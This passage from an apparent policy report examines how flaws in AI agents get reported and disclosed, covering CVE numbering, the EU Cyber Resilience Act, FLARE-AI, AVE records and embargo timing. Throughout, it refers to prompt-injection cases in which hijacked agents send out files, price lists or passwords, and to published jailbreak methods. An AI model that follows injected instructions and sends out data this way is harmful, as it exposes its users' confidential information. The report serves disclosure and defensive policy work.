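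Some at the forum were alarmed, but Gamblin argued that CVE exists to name flaws, that a longer list partly reflects better reporting, and that only a small share of records ever needs urgent action. A week later, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said the programme "will find a way to scale", Cybersecurity Dive reported from Black Hat. Cerkovnik, who had called for AI companies to take a larger part in the programme, has since become Anthropic's head of vulnerability disclosure, SecurityWeek reports.

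### Letting AI companies assign numbers

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out one response to the volume of reports, a six-month trial that lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their systems find in other organisations' software. A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply reproducible evidence and, where feasible, a proposed fix.

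The AI company can't assign a CVE number if the product's supplier is a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company has to work with that one. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the company must say that the supplier may choose who assigns the number. If no other CNA has published a record after 72 hours, the company can assign the number and publish a record itself.

The general CVE rules also contain a 72-hour limit, described earlier, but it applies when a flaw is already public and the supplier doesn't respond. In the trial, the flaw may still be secret. Three days is very little time for a volunteer to understand a report, write a patch and release it. The trial also tells companies to notify suppliers before publication and to avoid exposing users to unpatched flaws. A company that published after 72 hours just because it was allowed to would struggle to meet that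 requirement. Anthropic says in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that it will pace its reports to what maintainers can handle.

The trial covers flaws that models find in third-party software, not flaws in AI systems themselves. It applies, for example, if a model discovers that a small MCP server fails to check file locations. A researcher who hijacks the AI company's own agent reports it through the company's bounty programme, under the rules on scope and silence described above. Anthropic likewise keeps its principles for flaws it finds in other people's software separate from its policy on reports it receives.

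### What European law adds

All the policies so far are voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of products with digital components, is meant to make some reporting compulsory. In June 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, still gave 11 September as the start date for the reporting duties.

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have a similar timetable. The duties cover software sold in the EU and the online services that software needs to work. An agent that exists only as a website is largely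 outside the Act.

If the correspondence agent were a product the company had installed, its maker might have to report the price-list leak within 24 hours. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a product's susceptibility to attack, so "not designed to be hardened" would be a weak excuse for not reporting the leak. It is less clear whether a maker would have to report every successful injection separately or could treat them all as one known vulnerability.

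Guan's findings would not have triggered the duty, because it requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, and Guan's team only demonstrated the flaw. The time limit also starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. For a hijacked agent, that awareness may depend on whether the customer kept a record of what the agent read before it sent the files.

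## Proposals for disclosing flaws in agents

The Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for reporting exploited flaws, but a report on a hijacked agent also needs enough detail for somebody else to act on it. A researcher who got the correspondence agent to send out files would have to decide what to report, where to report it, and how much to publish while other companies' agents were still vulnerable to the same attack. Researchers, companies and public bodies have made proposals on all of this, most of them since 2024. There is little evidence so far of how well the newer proposals work.

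### What a report should contain

The most detailed proposal is FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free online form that produces machine-readable reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, it grew out of a 2024 workshop on independent AI testing, where participants asked for standard flaw reports and better ways to share them. Shayne Longpre of MIT and many co-authors argued for outside reporting in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), and some of them then built the form.

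For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting schemes and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while MITRE's form for AI incidents had 53. Most schemes collected only a model's name, although developers said they also needed its version and the product through which the finder had accessed it. Recipients also wanted to know whether a flaw was already public, but only two forms included this question.

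FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. Finders first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and their answers determine which questions follow. This design is a compromise between finders, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted detail.

The form accepts a wide range of reports because Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as anything that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer writes the statement of intent and scope and can list known limitations in it. The difference would matter for the code reviewer that Anthropic said was not designed to be hardened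 against prompt injection. Anthropic could argue under the 2024 definition that Guan had found a known limitation, but under the newer one a leaked password is a flaw even if the documentation lists that limitation.

The table compares a FLARE-AI report, a CVE record and a record in Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE), a new list of attacks on agents. The FLARE-AI column is based on a published example and a description of the optional fields, and the AVE column on the format in *Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records*.

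| Detail | FLARE-AI report | CVE record | AVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | In prose, unless the model is the affected product | No field, only a list of affected platforms |
| Tools | None in the example | No separate field | A score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for tool use |
| Permissions | The attacker's access, not the agent's | The attacker's access, plus optional notes on configuration | Scores for autonomy and access to sensitive data |
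| Trials run | Optional statistics | No field | No field |
| Successes | Optional statistics | No field | No field, only a score for unpredictable behaviour |
| Mitigation | None in the example | Optional | Advice on remedies and a factor for existing defences |

The severity of the price-list flaw depends on the agent being able to read outside mail and send files without approval, and none of the three formats has an obvious place to record that combination. A finder can describe such details in prose. CERT Coordination Center's *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026), for example, identifies the three internal tools at fault in an AI assistant. But other companies can't easily search prose for every flaw that requires a mail tool.

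The statistics are also optional in FLARE-AI, and the published example has none. Because success rates vary so much with the model and the software around it, a report that an injection "works" gives the recipient little to check. Asking for more is feasible. At the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, participants in the Generative Red Team 2 exercise prepared statistically valid reports about a model, and an independent panel settled disputes. However, the organisers had built a platform for this and told participants what the model was meant to do. A finder working alone can't count on having either the platform or that information.

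### Extending CVE or starting another list

Other companies can only use a report if they can find it. The table compares four proposals for where to record flaws and incidents.

| Proposal | Backers and their interests | Overlap with existing schemes | Evidence of use | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending CVE | Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products | Little | CNAs already number some flaws in agents | Flaws in identifiable products |
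| AVE | Bawbel, whose scanner uses the records | Considerable, with ATLAS and OWASP's lists | Bawbel's own scanner | Kinds of attack on agents |
| MITRE's AI incident database | MITRE, which also runs ATLAS | Some, with other incident collections | A working form, but no route to publication | AI incidents of any kind |
| AI-ISAC, a proposed centre for sharing warnings | The US government, with support from Palo Alto Networks | Disputed | Still being planned in February 2026 | Threats to AI security, with details undecided |

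The idea of extending CVE goes back at least to the Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a set of slides about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. The main argument for extending CVE is that security teams already use it, and Palo Alto Networks expects new standards to gain acceptance fastest as part of an existing system. The current rules allow CVE numbers for maliciously modified products, so Palo Alto Networks overstates the gap when it says that CVE leaves out harmful objects such as backdoored models. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that was malicious from the start.

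Longpre and colleagues write that only two CVE records concerned machine learning, well below the counts described earlier. CVE already has some coverage of machine learning, so the remaining question is whether its records can describe flaws in agents well enough.

Changing the record format could take a long time. At the CVE Program's July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys wanted records to show how several flaws combine in one attack. This would have helped with the three OpenClaw flaws described earlier. Other participants preferred stability because resources were limited.

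In the meantime, CNAs could do more with the existing fields. In its trial for AI companies, the CVE Program recommends recording the configurations that make an attack possible and the controls users can add if they can't update. The same fields could show, for example, that a flaw affects only agents with permission to send email unsupervised. The Program also suggests asking whether a function should have been exposed by default, which is often the central question with an agent.

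CVE has no product to sell, but suppliers often decide whether flaws in their own products get CVE numbers. CISA is the programme's only sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A CNA that specialised in agents might reduce the dependence on suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance has become a CNA and is organising research on flaws in agents, but TechInformed reports that it will at first number only flaws in its own software tools.

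In *Why we built AVE*, Chak argues on behalf of Bawbel for a separate list, because researchers give the same attack different names and scanners need a description of what a malicious skill looks like. Chak says the CVE records for MCP Inspector, Anthropic's Git server and Windsurf give neither the type of attack nor the remedy. The criticism is unfair to the first two, whose records list a weakness and a fixed version. It is closer to true of the Windsurf record, whose product fields are empty.

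Chak proposes using AVE alongside CVE. A mistake in an MCP client's code would get a CVE number, and a skill that makes an agent steal passwords would fall under AVE. But each AVE record covers a class of attack, such as "Agent Memory Poisoning", for which ATLAS already has a technique. A company could learn from an AVE number what kind of attack postmark-mcp was, but it would still need a malicious-package advisory to learn which package to remove.

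AVE's scores could also cause confusion. Bawbel says it uses version 0.8 of OWASP's AIVSS, but it averages the CVSS score with the sum of the ten agent factors, while OWASP's formula adds an uplift to the CVSS score. The first AVE record has a CVSS score of 8.5 and a factor sum of 7.5, which gives 8.0 under Bawbel's formula and 9.6 under OWASP's. Accounting for the agent's capabilities thus lowered the score from 8.5 to 8.0, when AIVSS is meant to raise it. A company that compared the two scores would wrongly think the flaw was less urgent.

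AVE had 48 entries when Chak wrote, and anyone may propose another if they can supply a real case or a working demonstration. So far, though, the standard is hard to separate from Bawbel's own product. The only user of AVE that Chak mentions is Bawbel's scanner, which links its findings to the records.

A second numbering system need not cause trouble if its numbers are easy to match to CVE numbers. GCVE lists the GitLab flaw described earlier as GCVE-0-2024-3303 alongside CVE-2024-3303, so software can convert one into the other. AVE's format, however, has fields for related OWASP and ATLAS entries but none for CVE numbers.

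### Sharing incidents

MITRE's incident database is a natural place to record the price-list leak as an event, whereas CVE and AVE record flaws or methods. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, MITRE's form covered 19 kinds of information, more than any other working form, and accepted incidents involving any company's AI. MITRE shares reports with other organisations but offers finders neither anonymity nor a route to publication. This arrangement may suit a company that wants to warn others without embarrassing itself, but outsiders can't see how many reports MITRE receives or what happens to them.

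It also has several alternatives. The OECD has published a reporting framework that some countries, including the Netherlands, use to share information internally. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes the AI Vulnerability Database, which volunteers and researchers run, as "rebuilt for the age of AI agents". The leak could reasonably go into all of these, so a researcher counting incidents across them would have to find the duplicates.

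An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a group whose member companies, usually from one industry, share warnings about attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC in July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would be the first ISAC devoted to a technology, and that its members might share information about flaws in AI models as well as attacks that use AI.

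On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said that a draft plan for an AI information-sharing center was going through government but had no timetable, according to Cybersecurity Dive and Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Andersen wanted to get the design right so that companies wouldn't later feel the need for a separate group. In the meantime, companies could use the voluntary procedures in a playbook from CISA (2025).

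The IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the technology industry, opposes creating a new body. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that there is no ISAC for phishing or any other method of attack, and that members already discuss AI threats in its forums. The IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping this work, but it is right that a new body would take time and money to build. However, its argument is mainly about attackers who use AI. When an agent is hijacked, the model's developer, the agent's maker and the tool's author would need to exchange technical details, and the IT-ISAC doesn't explain how its forums would arrange that.

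In July, the government announced another group, in which AI developers and essential services such as banks and hospitals share information about software flaws found by AI systems. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) lists avoiding duplicated work among its aims. The group's stated purpose doesn't cover hijacked agents, although its members presumably include many of the companies that would need to discuss them.

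Companies may also hesitate to share details for legal reasons. At the start of 2026, the US law that protects those who share threat data was in force only through short extensions. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, called for a long-term renewal and reported that the House had voted to extend the law to 30 September.

### Publishing before there is a complete fix

The usual reason for delaying publication is to give a supplier time to release a patch. For AVE, Bawbel's security policy gives the publisher of a faulty component 90 days, or 14 if the severity is critical, and allows publication after 14 days if the publisher doesn't respond. Registries are notified at the same time as publishers so that the registries can quarantine the component. This works for a malicious skill, which a registry can remove, but a general susceptibility to prompt injection may still be largely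 unfixed after 90 days.

The case for early notice is stronger for agents than for most software because owners can often protect themselves without a patch, for example by requiring approval for attachments. Secrecy may also protect less than suppliers hope. In its disclosure guide, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that an unfamiliar system is difficult to analyse, but determined attackers can overcome this difficulty, and it can also keep a vendor from testing its own product properly.

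Keeping reports secret also takes work. Jeremy Stanley coordinates reports for large open-source projects, with a maximum embargo of 90 days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Stanley writes that "our processes are bursting at the seams" from trying to handle the current high volume of reports in private. Stanley was discussing ordinary software flaws, but reports about agents would add to that volume.

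One reason to delay disclosure is that anyone can copy a published prompt and use it immediately. Another is that the supplier of a hosted agent may be able to restrict it for everyone within days, and until then a public warning may help attackers more than customers. Both reasons justify withholding the attack text for a time, but they are weaker reasons to withhold a warning that tells owners which permission to remove, unless the warning itself would make the attack obvious.

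In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a warning about jailbreaks that left out the attack prompts. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* explained in general terms two ways around the safety training of up to eight AI services, and named the affected services. Jailbreaks are less serious than hijacked agents, and CERT/CC rated these two as low severity on their own, so the case is a better test of the warning's format than of the risk.

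It also shows the problem with leaving out the evidence. DeepSeek replied that the supposed internal details in the example were hallucinations and that this was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its architecture. The CERT Coordination Center therefore listed DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first method, although the main text named it among the affected services. Without the prompts, readers couldn't judge who was right or test their own systems.

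Bawbel takes the opposite approach and rules out "redacted or partial disclosures". AVE records include examples of what an attack looks like, which scanners need but attackers can copy. Longpre and colleagues propose a middle course, giving the full technical details to developers and only the public part to incident databases. The maker of the correspondence agent could then test the stranger's message while other owners received the advice to require approval. Those owners would have to trust the maker's account of how well the repair worked, unless an independent coordinator also had the details.

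### Telling every supplier that shares the flaw

Guan had to report the same weakness separately to Anthropic, Google and GitHub. FLARE-AI lets a finder send one report to several chosen recipients, including CERT/CC through its coordination platform, VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC staff then review the report, contact other affected companies if warranted, and can assign CVE numbers and publish notes. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI team, says that a finder who spots a problem in one system usually doesn't check whether other suppliers' systems have it too.

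CERT/CC had done much of this for the two jailbreaks in 2025, although the university writes that the AI community had lacked a formal way to do it. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March, 50 days before it published on 25 April. It notified Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, which gave X 17 days. It listed no statement from six of the seven companies. Microsoft's Copilot was also among the affected services, but CERT/CC had no entry for Microsoft.

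An independent coordinator can publish a flaw even when suppliers don't respond. None of the three companies' own programmes offered this in Guan's case. FLARE-AI makes it easier to reach such a coordinator but can't make the suppliers respond.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) instead proposes that companies subscribe to tags on flaw reports. Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports that affect cybersecurity. Such subscriptions could have helped developers who used the same five models as Kiro Web, but this would depend on finders knowing which models were involved and tagging them consistently.

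FLARE-AI has broad but recent support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies most likely to be the subject of reports, helped shape the form through a consultation that also included academics, coordinators and security researchers. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with researchers who reported real flaws they had already found, but left it to future work to measure whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They warn that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI by default keeps no copy of what people enter.

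### Protecting the finder

A finder may break a company's terms of service by testing its agent. Bugcrowd quotes supporters of outside testing, who warn that broad readings of these terms "can deter flaw discovery" because they may prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection. A ban on automatic collection is a particular problem for prompt injection, since a finder has to run the attack many times to report a success rate.

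The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and within stated limits. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* and Longpre and colleagues both support one for AI. Bugcrowd does too, but it is paid to run disclosure programmes and would probably gain customers if more companies adopted such rules. In the United States, limited exemptions from copyright law already permit some research on protected systems.

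A promise from one company covers only part of an agent. The maker of the correspondence agent could permit testing of its own product, but not of the parts that belong to the mail provider, the author of an MCP server or the model's developer. A finder who uses only test accounts and planted files avoids most of the danger to other people's data, but may still break the terms of a company that has made no promise. None of these proposals explains how to get all of an agent's suppliers to agree.

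Finding out what a company permits can also be difficult. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and, according to Longpre and colleagues, found that many had no clearly defined channel for reports. Anonymous reporting would give finders some protection, but only three of the 12 schemes that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allowed it. It is also harder to ask an anonymous finder for the details needed to reproduce an attack.

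A company's promise cannot protect a finder if the evidence itself is illegal. For example, if an agent produces sexual images of children, even keeping a copy for the report may be a crime. Only one of the 12 schemes, FLARE-AI, gave guidance on this. It stops the normal submission and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities.
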